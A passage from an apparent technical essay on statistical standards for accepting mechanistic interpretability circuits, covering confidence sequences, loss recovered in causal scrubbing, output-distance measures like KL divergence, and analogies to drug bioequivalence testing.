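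Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals constructed so that the chance of any of them ever missing the true value is at most 5 percent. A researcher can then look after every trial and stop whenever they like. The simpler of the two constructions starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval for the average of n bounded scores with half-width

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted error rate. With 2,000 trials and δ = 0.05, this is 0.030. To allow for repeated looks, Asiaee divides the 5 percent among all possible sample sizes, in shares proportional to 1/n². The interval after one trial gets about 3 percent, the interval after ten gets 0.03 percent, and so on, and all the shares together add up to 5 percent. At 2,000 trials the half-width is now 0.070, more than twice as large.

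The other construction uses bets. Each candidate value m of the true average is assigned an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets that m is wrong. Before each trial the gambler picks a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5, and after a score of Y their money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y − m). If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The confidence interval consists of the values of m whose gamblers have not reached $20.

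The betting method needs far fewer trials when the scores hardly vary. To certify 90 percent fidelity, a researcher must rule out a disagreement rate of 10 percent. If the two networks never disagree, the gambler betting against that rate (m = 0.1) gains up to 5 percent per trial and passes $20 after 62 trials. When Asiaee compared a network with itself, certification took 64 trials. The Hoeffding version took 889 because the width of its interval depends only on the number of trials.

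Asiaee tested the error rates in 500 simulated evaluations, checking the interval after every ten trials and stopping once it excluded a chosen value. At the 95 percent level, the betting intervals contained the true value 96.6 percent of the time. The Hoeffding intervals always contained it, so they were wider than necessary.

### Hunting for failures and choosing among candidates

A researcher who notices a failure will want to try more interventions like it. A plain average over the resulting sample overstates the failure rate. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the probability of its intervention under the declared distribution, divided by its probability under the distribution actually used.

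Suppose that 10 percent of the declared interventions are risky and cause disagreement 40 percent of the time, while the others never do. The true disagreement rate is then 4 percent. If the researcher makes half the trials risky, the plain average is 20 percent. Weighting each risky trial by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 brings the average back to 4 percent. The researcher always draws a fixed share of the trials from the declared distribution to keep any weight from growing too large.

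In Asiaee's experiments, this rarely saved time. One task was to show that a poor simplification, with a fidelity of about 0.55, fell below 0.70. Random sampling took a median of 88 trials over five repetitions. A sampler that learned from past failures took a median of 118, although it was faster in three of the five. Another task was to certify 90 percent fidelity for a simplification whose true fidelity was about 92 percent. Random sampling took 1,217 trials and the learning sampler took 3,800. The weighting keeps the estimate valid when someone searches for counterexamples, but it doesn't make certification faster.

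Researchers also tend to test many circuits and report the best, which is likely to be partly lucky. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each gambler would need $2,000 instead of $20, and a flawless candidate would need about 156 trials instead of 62 to reach the 90 percent threshold. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead repeats the whole selection procedure under a null hypothesis that the labels within each pair are interchangeable. This shows whether the winner is better than selection alone would produce. According to the paper, rejecting the null doesn't establish that the winning set is minimal or unique.

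### What the certificates covered

Asiaee's first experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. The network's second hidden layer has 512 units, and each simplification kept some of them. Variance-based pruning kept the units whose activations varied most, random pruning kept a random selection, and the "soft" method merged units using learned formulas. Each trial was an interchange intervention between two images. Asiaee swapped each retained unit with probability p, in both the original and the simplified network, and compared the digits the two networks predicted.

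| Simplification | Fidelity at p = 0.5 | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Trials to certify 90% at p = 0.1 (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based, 256 units | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 |
| Soft, 256 units | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 |
| Random, 256 units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 |
| Soft, 64 units | 0.462 | 0.929 | 1,813 |
| Variance-based, 64 units | 0.364 | 0.633 | Not certified |

The swap probability p affects the results more than the method does. With p = 0.1, keeping a random half of the units was enough for a 90 percent certificate, but with p = 0.5, no simplification came close to that level. Both sets of results are correct, but they apply to different swap probabilities, so a certificate means very little unless it states p.

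The choice of interval construction also mattered. The soft method at 256 units needed 342 trials for a 95 percent certificate with betting and 9,849 with Hoeffding. When Asiaee compared the soft method directly with random pruning at p = 0.5, its disagreement rate was 0.033 lower. The betting interval (±0.016) excluded zero, so the soft method was better. The Hoeffding interval (±0.067) included zero, which left the comparison unresolved.

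Asiaee also varied the measure of disagreement. For swap probabilities up to 0.2, three measures gave overlapping confidence intervals, with fidelity between 0.94 and 0.99. At 0.5, however, counting changed predictions gave a fidelity of 0.674, while a clipped version of KL divergence, which compares the full output probabilities, gave 0.578. These two confidence intervals did not overlap, so more data would not have removed the difference.

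The second experiment measured recovery on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Five circuits with between 3 and 13 attention heads had average recoveries from 0.959 to 0.972. With the betting method, the 13-head circuit reached the 90 percent threshold after 102 trials and the 95 percent threshold after 357. A circuit of only 3 name mover heads reached the same thresholds after 110 and 840 trials, so the other heads made little difference to recovery. With the Hoeffding method, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 trials to reach 90 percent, and none of the circuits reached 95 percent within the budget of 2,000 trials.

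Circuits for this task earn certificates easily, although the published one failed all three of the idealised tests. The circuits are different, and so are the experiments. Shi and colleagues cut off everything outside the circuit and counted how often the score fell at all. Asiaee started from a corrupted run, restored the circuit's heads, and measured how much of the behaviour returned. A circuit could fall slightly short on most prompts, and so fail the equivalence test, while recovering 97 percent of the behaviour on average.

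### The missing threshold

Asiaee used thresholds of 90, 95 and 99 percent without arguing for any of them. The paper's checklist for reporting results includes the input distribution, the intervention distribution and the score, but not the threshold. The threshold can't be derived mathematically, because the confidence sequence shows that fidelity is above some number, and whether that number is high enough depends on how someone plans to use the explanation. Asiaee also stresses that the method only makes the estimate reliable, and that a certificate doesn't guarantee that the chosen metric captures the mechanism.

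Even a formal proof depends on a tolerance that the user chooses. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within the tolerance for every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. A variant covers every set of activations that the parts outside the circuit could take over such a region. On image models, they found that tiny changes to the input could break circuits chosen by the usual sampling methods. A proof of this kind is a much stronger guarantee than a bound on an average, and it puts the burden of proof entirely on the circuit.

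Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, did fix their thresholds before collecting new data. They studied whether a name mover head in the indirect object circuit has the same effect on the logit difference after a change to one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. They ran the model with both heads' outputs normal, with each replaced alone, and with both replaced. If the effects simply add up, then

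Y(both) − Y(first only) − Y(second only) + Y(neither) = 0,

where Y is the logit difference. In an exploratory study, the typical size of this quantity was 0.007 logits. Kadu and colleagues then registered two criteria for 24 new prompts, drawn from 8 sentence templates. In at least 7 templates, the typical size had to be below 0.10 logits, and also below 1 percent of the range of the name mover's own effect. All 8 templates met both criteria, with values of at most 0.018 logits and 0.88 percent.

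This procedure has a declared endpoint and margin and uses fresh data, but it isn't an equivalence test. The criteria apply to the measured values, with no confidence bound, and Kadu and colleagues make no inference beyond the 8 templates. They also chose both margins after seeing the exploratory results. The limit of 0.10 logits was about 14 times the value they had already measured, so the new prompts were very unlikely to exceed it. They consider the 1 percent limit more informative, and the highest template came fairly close to it.

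## Loss as the endpoint

A researcher has to choose what to measure before setting a margin. The usual choice is loss, which is easy to compute and directly related to how well the model performs. But a reduced model can match the original's loss while computing something quite different, and it can also have a lower loss than the original because the hypothesis is wrong.

### Loss recovered

The causal scrubbing percentages given earlier, such as 88 percent for the parentheses model, are values of a measure called loss recovered. Redwood Research defines it as

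loss recovered = 100% × (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random).

L_model is the original model's loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the permitted swaps, and L_random is its loss with shuffled labels. If the three losses are 0.2, 0.6 and 2.2, the hypothesis recovers 80 percent of the gap between L_random and L_model.

Redwood Research chose shuffled labels as the baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. The hypothesis that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs, which someone could propose without knowing how the model works, scores exactly zero. The baseline is generous because a confident model has a higher loss on shuffled labels than someone who knows only how common each label is. The percentage can exceed 100 when the scrubbed model has a lower loss than the original.

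An equivalence test can use the plain difference L_scrubbed − L_model. The shortfall from 100 percent is this difference divided by L_random − L_model, so a margin of 0.1 in the example is equivalent to 5 percentage points.

Redwood Research preferred comparing the two models' average loss to comparing their outputs directly, because part of a model's output may be noise, and a hypothesis that had to reproduce every output would have to explain the noise too. Redwood's extreme example is an untrained network with random weights, which does nothing interesting but still gives a particular output for every input. One of the researchers also argued that loss is "inherently meaningful", whereas people rarely care about the distance from the original outputs for its own sake.

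### Different functions with the same loss

A reader of the causal scrubbing appendix replied with a counterexample. A network has learned to compute sin x, and a researcher tests a hypothesis about it on data where the correct answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, the network's mean squared error is the average of sin² x, which is 1/2. Suppose the scrubbed network computes cos x instead. The average of cos² x is also 1/2, so the loss hasn't changed and the hypothesis passes at any margin. Yet the average squared difference between the two functions is 1, twice the loss itself. (Shuffling labels that are all 0 changes nothing, so the percentage here is strictly 0/0. With any baseline above 1/2 it is 100.)

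The Redwood researcher answered that the metric should depend on the question. Loss on these labels suits the question of why the network does as badly as it does, and cosine does exactly as badly. For the question of why the network tracks a sine wave, the metric should be the distance from sin x. The reader objected that nobody could choose that metric for a real network, because nobody would know beforehand that it computes a sine. This objection seems decisive for an acceptance rule, because a mechanistic hypothesis is about how the network produces its outputs, and cosine produces different outputs.

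The lower the loss two models share, the less their outputs can differ. If both have a mean squared error of L, the average squared difference between their outputs is at most 4L. With L = 1/2 the limit is 2, and −sin x reaches it. With L = 0.001 the limit is 0.004, so the outputs are nearly equal on average.

Experiments on small artificial programs fit this pattern. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested 24 hypotheses about the fixed order in which one program added four digits. Hypotheses equivalent to the truth had a scrubbed loss of about 0, and the others had higher losses the more of the computation they got wrong. The program never made a mistake, so scrubbing couldn't lower its loss on some inputs to offset increases on others.

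They then tried programs that make mistakes. One was supposed to add up a list of numbers whose last element was always 1 or −1, but its answer was always 2 too high, so its mean absolute error was 2. The false hypothesis was that the program ignores the last element. Causal scrubbing therefore replaced that element with one from another list:

- Half the time the new element was the same, and the error stayed at 2.
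- A quarter of the time −1 replaced 1, which cancelled the program's mistake and left an error of 0.
- A quarter of the time 1 replaced −1, which made the error 4.

The average is still 2. Random labels gave 6, so the hypothesis recovered 100 percent of the loss.

TOST would not have helped. The differences in loss average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. With a margin of 0.1, about 1,700 inputs would give an 80 percent chance of accepting the false hypothesis, and more data would make acceptance more likely. Squared error would have shown that the hypothesis was false, because the same swaps raise the mean squared error from 4 to 6, but it is also the loss that failed to separate sine from cosine.

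### When a false hypothesis improves the loss

Swaps can also make a model look better than it is. In an example from the causal scrubbing appendix, a model is given a number and asked to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. In EASY mode, a correct guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In HARD mode, a correct guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in either mode. The two modes are equally common, and the model's best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and say "I don't know" in HARD mode.

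The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that should produce the same output under the hypothesis. For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, half the possible replacements are other HARD inputs with the answer 1, on which the model says "I don't know". The other half are EASY inputs on which it guesses 1. With an EASY replacement, the model outputs 1 and earns 10 points for answering the original HARD input correctly, but only because scrubbing used the correct answer to choose the replacement.

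The swaps do some harm on EASY inputs. Half the replacements are EASY inputs with the same guess, worth 0.5 points on average, and the other half are HARD inputs, on which the model outputs "I don't know".

| Mode | Original model's average score | Scrubbed model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| EASY | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| HARD | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 0.25 | 2.625 |

A non-inferiority test would accept this hypothesis, but an equivalence test would reject it. The score rises by 2.375, and the individual differences have a standard deviation of about 4.5. With 100 inputs, the 90 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 1.6 to 3.1, far outside an equivalence margin of, say, 0.5.

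Less contrived hypotheses can have the same effect. Redwood Research notes that networks often contain components that suppress a rule in case it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, these components only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that leaves them out improves the score. A hypothesis can also improve the score by ignoring a correlation. If a model's noise consists of two equal terms that always move together, drawing them from separate inputs halves the variance of the noise, and therefore its contribution to the squared error.

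Circuits found in real models sometimes outscore the full models. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested several circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, measuring faithfulness by the logit difference on a scale where the original model scores 1. Under mean ablation, circuits from two automated search methods, ACDC and Edge Pruning, scored 1.167 and 1.486. Both would pass any non-inferiority test but reproduced only about 12 and 11 percent of the model's wrong answers.

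Some researchers nevertheless use a one-sided threshold. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. This target doesn't depend on the original model's loss.

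*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* applied a similar search to a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05. A model trained on ordinary stories would probably not continue the phrase that way, so its own loss was presumably high, and a two-sided comparison would have rejected the circuit. The search used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation.

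Researchers use "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the model. In *MIB*, a standard benchmark for circuit-finding methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) score the two separately, each over a range of circuit sizes. The first score is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best, so going above 1 also counts against a method. They recommend the second for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

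*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to the second score. A method that correctly finds components with a strong negative effect will include them in its circuits, which lowers the circuits' performance and so increases their distance from 1. The objection is fair when the score is used to rank search methods, because a small circuit may contain the harmful components before it contains the helpful ones that outweigh them. It matters less when deciding whether to accept a finished circuit, because one that performs well below the model is still missing something.

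A two-sided test can still accept a wrong hypothesis. Redwood Research points out that a spurious gain can offset the omission of something useful elsewhere and bring the average back within the margin. When Zhang and colleagues used resampling instead of mean ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits scored 1.002, almost exactly the same as the model, but reproduced only 17.6 percent of the model's errors.

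As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis and seeing whether the score changes much. In the hash game, the adversary would add that the mode matters. HARD inputs could then be swapped only with HARD inputs, and the average would drop from 2.625 back to 0.25. Redwood Research had no general way to combine two hypotheses that describe the network with incompatible graphs.

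### Looking below the average

Drug regulators face a similar problem with endpoints. In its 2015 guidance on biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs, the FDA says that measurements of a drug's level in the body and its biological effects are generally more sensitive to differences than clinical outcomes are. For example, measuring the hormone that regulates the thyroid is a better way to compare two thyroid hormone products than waiting for symptoms to change. In a 2025 notice, the FDA said that laboratory analysis is also generally more sensitive than a comparative efficacy trial. Average loss resembles a clinical outcome. It may be what people ultimately care about, but quite different computations can produce the same value.

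A simple improvement is to average the absolute difference in loss or score on each input, so that positive and negative differences can't cancel. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* defines faithfulness this way. In the addition example, the average absolute difference is 1, although the difference between the averages is 0. This endpoint can't be negative, so the test needs only an upper limit. The drawback is that random variation adds to the difference instead of averaging out, which removes part of the reason for using loss.

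The average still has to cover many inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit may agree with the model on one input by coincidence. Adding more of the right components can then worsen agreement on that input while bringing the circuit's overall function closer to the model's.

Researchers can also test subgroups separately. In the addition example, the loss falls from 2 to 1 on lists ending in 1 and rises from 2 to 3 on lists ending in −1. An equivalence test within either group would reject the hypothesis. A natural choice is to group inputs by a feature that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, as here, but this doesn't always work.

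Zhang and colleagues split inputs by whether the original model answers correctly. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a reduced model cannot do better than the original on inputs the original got right, or worse on those it got wrong, so gains and losses cannot cancel within either group. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 small made 884 errors in 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right but only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the circuit gave the right name on the rest of the model's errors. Its overall accuracy was therefore about 99.4 percent, against 99.1 percent for the model, so it would pass an equivalence test on accuracy with a margin of one percentage point despite disagreeing with the model on most of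 the model's errors.

Part of the gap could arise because models tend to err when two answers are nearly tied and a small disturbance can change the result. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close to a tie. The gap narrowed in some other tasks but remained for every indirect object circuit.

They also searched for what the 26-head circuit was missing. Restoring 63 combinations of head and word position raised its agreement with the model's errors from 14 to 75 percent on a new set of 26,000 prompts. The larger circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers. Overall agreement therefore rose by only 31 prompts, or 0.12 percentage points, which hardly shows the improvement on errors.

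A rule that requires equivalence in every subgroup doesn't need a stricter significance cutoff, just as the two halves of TOST don't, because every test must pass. But it needs enough inputs in the smallest group. At GPT-2 small's error rate, collecting 300 errors takes about 34,000 prompts.

Another option is to limit the differences on nearly all inputs instead of their average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates how many inputs this requires. With 1,049 independent inputs, the sixth-largest difference is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. A researcher could accept the hypothesis if that bound is below the margin. The paper uses KL divergence, but the calculation also works for differences in loss. For the indirect object circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the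 99th percentile was 9.25. Many of the worst cases involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to them.

A limit on the 99th percentile leaves 1 percent of inputs unconstrained. GPT-2 small makes errors on 0.9 percent of inputs in this task, so a circuit could reproduce none of these errors and still pass.

Comparing losses separately on every input can still miss changes in a model's outputs. If the correct answer is always 0, for example, sin x and −sin x have the same squared error at every point. A language model's usual loss depends only on the probability it gives the right word, so two models can have identical losses while favouring different wrong words. A reader of *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* suggested keeping the loss function but using the original model's outputs as the correct answers.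 The loss then measures how much the reduced model's outputs differ from the original's.

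## Distance between outputs as the endpoint

A researcher can also run both models on the same input and measure how far apart their outputs are. This needs no correct answers, so it works on unlabelled data. Critics object that it penalises a hypothesis for not explaining noise, and that it can miss components that cancel each other out.

### Three measures of distance

A language model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next word. Write p for the original model's probabilities on some input and q for the reduced model's. Two measures of the distance between them are common:

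- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any event, where an event is any set of words, such as all the names. It runs from 0 to 1.
- KL divergence is KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the outputs are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

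For a model that outputs a number, the usual choice is the squared distance (g − f)², where f is the original model's output and g is the reduced model's.

Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "Mary", 0.2 to "John" and 0.1 to "him", while the reduced model assigns 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. If "Mary" is correct, both models have the same loss, but their outputs differ by 0.1 in total variation and 0.069 nats in KL divergence.

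KL divergence depends on the order of the models. If the original model p splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 and the reduced model q splits it 0.99 to 0.01, KL(p‖q) is 0.14 but KL(q‖p) is 0.07. A test therefore has to specify the direction. KL(p‖q) is the more natural choice here because it is the extra loss the reduced model would incur if the original model's outputs were the correct answers.

### How distance relates to loss

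Let r be the true probabilities of the next word on some input. The reduced model's expected loss is −Σ rᵢ ln qᵢ, which equals the entropy of r plus KL(r‖q). The original's loss is the same entropy plus KL(r‖p). Subtracting one from the other leaves

L_reduced − L_original = KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p).

A loss margin thus limits how much further the reduced model is from the truth than the original is. The two models can be equally far from the truth and still far from each other. If the original is perfect (p = r), the second term is zero and the loss gap equals KL(p‖q). Otherwise, the loss gap equals KL(p‖q) only by coincidence.

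In an invented example, the next word is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, but the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. Its loss is 0.916.

| Reduced model's probability of "yes" | Change in loss | KL(p‖q) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.288 | 0.044 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.223 | 0.193 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.832 | 0.6 |

Of the reduced models, the one with the same loss as the original behaves least like it. Loss increases most for the one that behaves most like the original, because the original was already overconfident and this reduced model is more so.

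Ordinary calibration does not guarantee that the two endpoints agree. A model's 80 percent predictions may come true 80 percent of the time overall, but always on half of the inputs and 60 percent of the time on the other half. The endpoints are guaranteed to agree only when the model assigns the right probabilities on each input. Circuit research often uses tasks where this condition fails by design. If "Mary" is always the right answer, its true probability is 1, and any lower probability from the model is wrong.

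For squared error, with y as the correct answer, the corresponding identity is

(g − y)² − (f − y)² = (g − f)² + 2(g − f)(f − y).

The left side is the change in loss, and the first term on the right is the squared distance. The cross term is negative when the change in output tends to correct the original's errors. With f = sin x, g = cos x and y = 0, the squared distance averages 1 and the cross term averages −1, so the loss doesn't change. In the earlier addition program, the swaps moved the answer up as often as down, so the cross term averaged zero and the loss rose by the full squared distance of 2.

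The average cross term can't exceed 2√(DL) in size, where D is the average squared distance and L is the original's loss. This bound approaches zero as L does, so the two endpoints converge for a model that makes almost no errors. For a model that does make errors, they can differ substantially even when the distance is small. With L = 0.5 and D = 0.01, for example, the loss could rise by as much as 0.15.

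When causal scrubbing uses the original model's outputs as the correct answers, the researcher must measure the distance between the original and scrubbed models' outputs on each input before averaging. Redwood Research mentions in a footnote that any distance metric could measure the deviation of the scrubbed model's average output. But two models can have the same average output and still differ on individual inputs, just as sine and cosine differ even though both average zero over a full cycle.

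Redwood Research also lets a researcher rewrite the function being explained, which includes the metric, as any other function that gives the same values. If a model performs perfectly, its loss is always zero, so the researcher can rewrite the function as the constant zero, which needs no explanation. This is always possible when the model's own outputs are treated as the correct answers, as they are in a test based on output distance. Such a test should therefore allow rewrites of the model but not of the model and metric together.

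### What a distance margin guarantees

A Redwood researcher objected that KL divergence is rarely what anyone cares about. It is true that a figure such as 0.02 nats means little by itself. Pinsker's inequality converts it into something more familiar:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

The same limit holds for averages over inputs, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. If the average KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the average total variation is at most √0.01 = 0.1. The two models' probabilities for any output event then differ by at most 0.1 on average. Giving the right answer is one such event, so if the models sample their answers from their output distributions, their accuracy differs by at most 10 percentage points.

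The limit is almost exact for events with a probability near 0.5. For example, moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 requires a divergence of 0.0204 nats. But a change of 0.1 is huge for an initially rare event, which is a problem for safety claims.

The average also limits how many inputs can show a large change. Changing the probability of some event by 0.5 takes at least 0.5 nats, so an average of 0.02 nats allows a change that large on at most 4 percent of inputs.

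A tighter guarantee requires a much smaller margin. Limiting the average change to 0.01 instead of 0.1 requires an average KL divergence of 0.0002 nats instead of 0.02. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing, because total variation can't exceed 1. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* found an average of 5.15 for the indirect object circuit, well above that limit.

A researcher who wants a guarantee about probabilities can also set the margin directly on total variation. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a few extreme inputs can't dominate the average, and methods that require bounded scores can use it without clipping. KL divergence responds more strongly when the reduced model assigns a probability near zero to a word and the original model does not. The choice of measure can affect the test's result, as Asiaee found when two measures of disagreement gave clearly different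 fidelities at a high swap probability.

The objection still partly holds because all these measures ignore what words mean. Moving 0.2 of probability from "sofa" to "couch" counts as much as moving it from "Mary" to "John". The researcher can group words that mean the same and compare the total probability of each group. Grouping never increases the total variation or the KL divergence, so a reduced model that is within the margin on the full output is also within it on any grouping.

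### Average and individual bioequivalence

Drug regulators have faced a similar choice, because the standard bioequivalence test compares only averages. Suppose half the patients absorb 50 percent more from a generic than from the original, and the other half absorb a third less. On the logarithmic scale these changes are +0.405 and −0.405, so the average is unchanged. With enough volunteers the generic would pass the test, even though everyone who switched to it would get a substantially different dose.

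Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, trace the concern to two biostatisticians, Anderson and Hauck, who asked in 1990 whether products that are equivalent on average are also equivalent in individual patients. Their concept of individual bioequivalence entered US guidance in 2001. Under the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), the criterion was

[(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_D² + (σ²_WT − σ²_WR)] / σ² ≤ θ.

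The symbols have the following meanings, all on the logarithmic scale:

- μ_T and μ_R are the average exposures from the test product (the generic) and the reference product (the original).
- σ_D² is the variance, from patient to patient, of the difference between the two products.
- σ²_WT and σ²_WR measure how much exposure varies when the same patient takes the same product again.
- σ² is σ²_WR or a fixed constant, whichever is larger.

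*Sample Size Determination for Individual Bioequivalence Inference* gives the FDA's constant as 0.04 and its limit θ as 2.4948. In the invented example, the averages are equal and σ_D² is 0.405² = 0.164. If the two products are equally consistent and σ² is 0.04, the criterion is 0.164/0.04 = 4.1, so the generic fails because this exceeds θ.

The numerator is the expected squared difference between the two products in the same patient, minus the expected squared difference between two doses of the original, which corrects for noise. A neural network normally gives the same output for the same input, so if inputs stand in for patients, the within-patient variances are zero. The numerator then reduces to the square of the average difference between the two models' outputs plus the variance of that difference. This sum is the average squared distance between the outputs.

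The FDA never made this the general rule. Even in 2001 it recommended average bioequivalence for most studies, and Schall and Endrenyi report that it left the individual criterion out of its next guidance, in 2003. Critics had called the criterion a theoretical solution to a theoretical problem, because nobody had published evidence of a clinical failure with a product that passed the average test.

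It was also harder to use, because researchers must give volunteers the same product more than once to estimate how much exposure varies within a patient. The FDA recommended four dosing periods instead of the usual two. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (2026) adds that the criterion combines averages and variances in a single number, so an improvement in one can offset a worsening in the other. Suppose the within-patient variance is 0.09 for the original and 0.04 for the generic. With the FDA's constants, the generic could meet the criterion while delivering 69 percent more of the drug on average. The FDA guarded against this by also requiring the observed ratio of the averages to lie between 80 and 125 percent.

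The FDA's 2022 draft of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* describes the individual approach as "not currently used in the regulatory setting". The agency finalised the guidance in May 2026, replacing the 2001 version. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence*, the final version covers average bioequivalence and population bioequivalence, which compares averages and total variability but not the effect of switching on each patient.

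These reasons for settling for averages mostly don't apply to circuits. Regulators had decades of experience in which products that passed on average also worked in patients, but in interpretability, several circuits have matched or beaten the model's average score while reproducing few of its errors. Comparing outputs on each input also takes almost no extra work, because researchers already run the circuit and the full model on the same inputs.

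### Whether a hypothesis should have to explain noise

Redwood Research preferred average loss mainly because matching every output would require explaining noise, and a simple calculation supports this concern. Let a model's output be s(x) + n(x), where s(x) is the correct answer and n(x) is an error with no useful structure, mean zero and variance v. A researcher correctly identifies the part of the network that computes s and resamples everything else. The reduced model now outputs s(x) plus the error from some other input. Its mean squared error is still v, so the loss hasn't changed, but its average squared distance from the original output is 2v. A test with a margin below 2v would therefore reject a hypothesis that is right about everything except the noise.

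Drug trials have a similar problem. Schall and Endrenyi quote the observation that a drug whose exposure varies a lot "may not be found bioequivalent to itself". For such drugs, the FDA now widens the limits on the average in proportion to how much exposure to the original drug varies within a patient. This scaling is one of the ideas from the work on individual bioequivalence that outlasted it.

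Testing a network has no direct counterpart to giving a second dose of the same drug. A researcher could instead train a second copy from a different random starting point and measure its distance from the original. If both copies learn s but make unrelated errors, that distance is also 2v, and the correct hypothesis is no further from the original than a retrained copy. The same baseline also applies to Redwood's extreme example of an untrained network. The hypothesis that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs would produce a large distance, but so would another untrained network.

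This remedy takes a lot of compute for large models, and it can make the test too lenient. If the original network has learned a peculiar behaviour that the second copy lacks, the difference counts as noise, and a hypothesis that omits the behaviour is not penalised. That would be a serious flaw if the researcher is looking for that behaviour.

Researchers also risk dismissing variation as noise too early. The published circuit for the indirect object task reproduced few of GPT-2 small's errors, which might have made those errors look random. When Zhang and colleagues restored some of the missing heads, the circuit reproduced most of them. Most of what the hypothesis had left out was therefore reproducible computation in identifiable parts of the network. Researchers should have evidence for setting variation aside as noise, and a small amount of noise can fit within the margin.

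### Components that cancel

A Redwood researcher raised another problem in reply to the sine example. Suppose a network computes sin x + sin x − sin x, using one component for each term, and someone proposes that only the first component matters. Zeroing the other two leaves sin x, so the outputs match on every input and the distance is zero by any measure, yet the hypothesis omits two active components that cancel. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where some heads counteract the name movers.

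This is not a reason to prefer loss, because models with identical outputs also have identical losses. The Redwood researcher acknowledged that comparing outputs would produce fewer false positives. What matters here is which internal changes the test makes. The hypothesis implies that the second and third components can take their values from any input, and there are several ways to do that:

- If both take their values from the same other input x′, the output is sin x + sin x′ − sin x′ = sin x, and the distance is zero.
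- If they take their values from two separate inputs, the added terms no longer cancel, and the average squared distance is 1.
- If only the second component changes, the output is sin x′, and the average squared distance is again 1.

By default, causal scrubbing draws all the unimportant activations that feed a node from a single input, so it would miss the omission here. Redwood Research allows drawing each activation from a separate input, and regards this as a test of a more specific hypothesis. It doesn't recommend doing this everywhere, because the result would depend on how the researcher divides the network into nodes, and the network would receive combinations of activations that never normally occur.

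The adversary that Redwood Research proposed to check hypotheses would also expose the problem. It could add the claim that the third component matters. The test would then hold that component fixed and swap only the second, and the distance would rise from 0 to 1.

### Separate scores in MIB

The MIB benchmark's separate scores for performance and for distance from the model both start from a circuit's faithfulness, which Mueller and colleagues define as

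f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The quantity m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer that would be right for an altered prompt. They average f for the performance score, and its distance from 1 for the distance score, over circuits ranging from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them.

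One method did best on average on both scores. It estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, averaged over several steps between the original prompt and the altered one. But the rankings can also differ sharply, as they did for Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects:

| Method | Performance (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
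| Neurons, averaged gradients | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| Neurons, single gradient | 1.69 | 0.32 |
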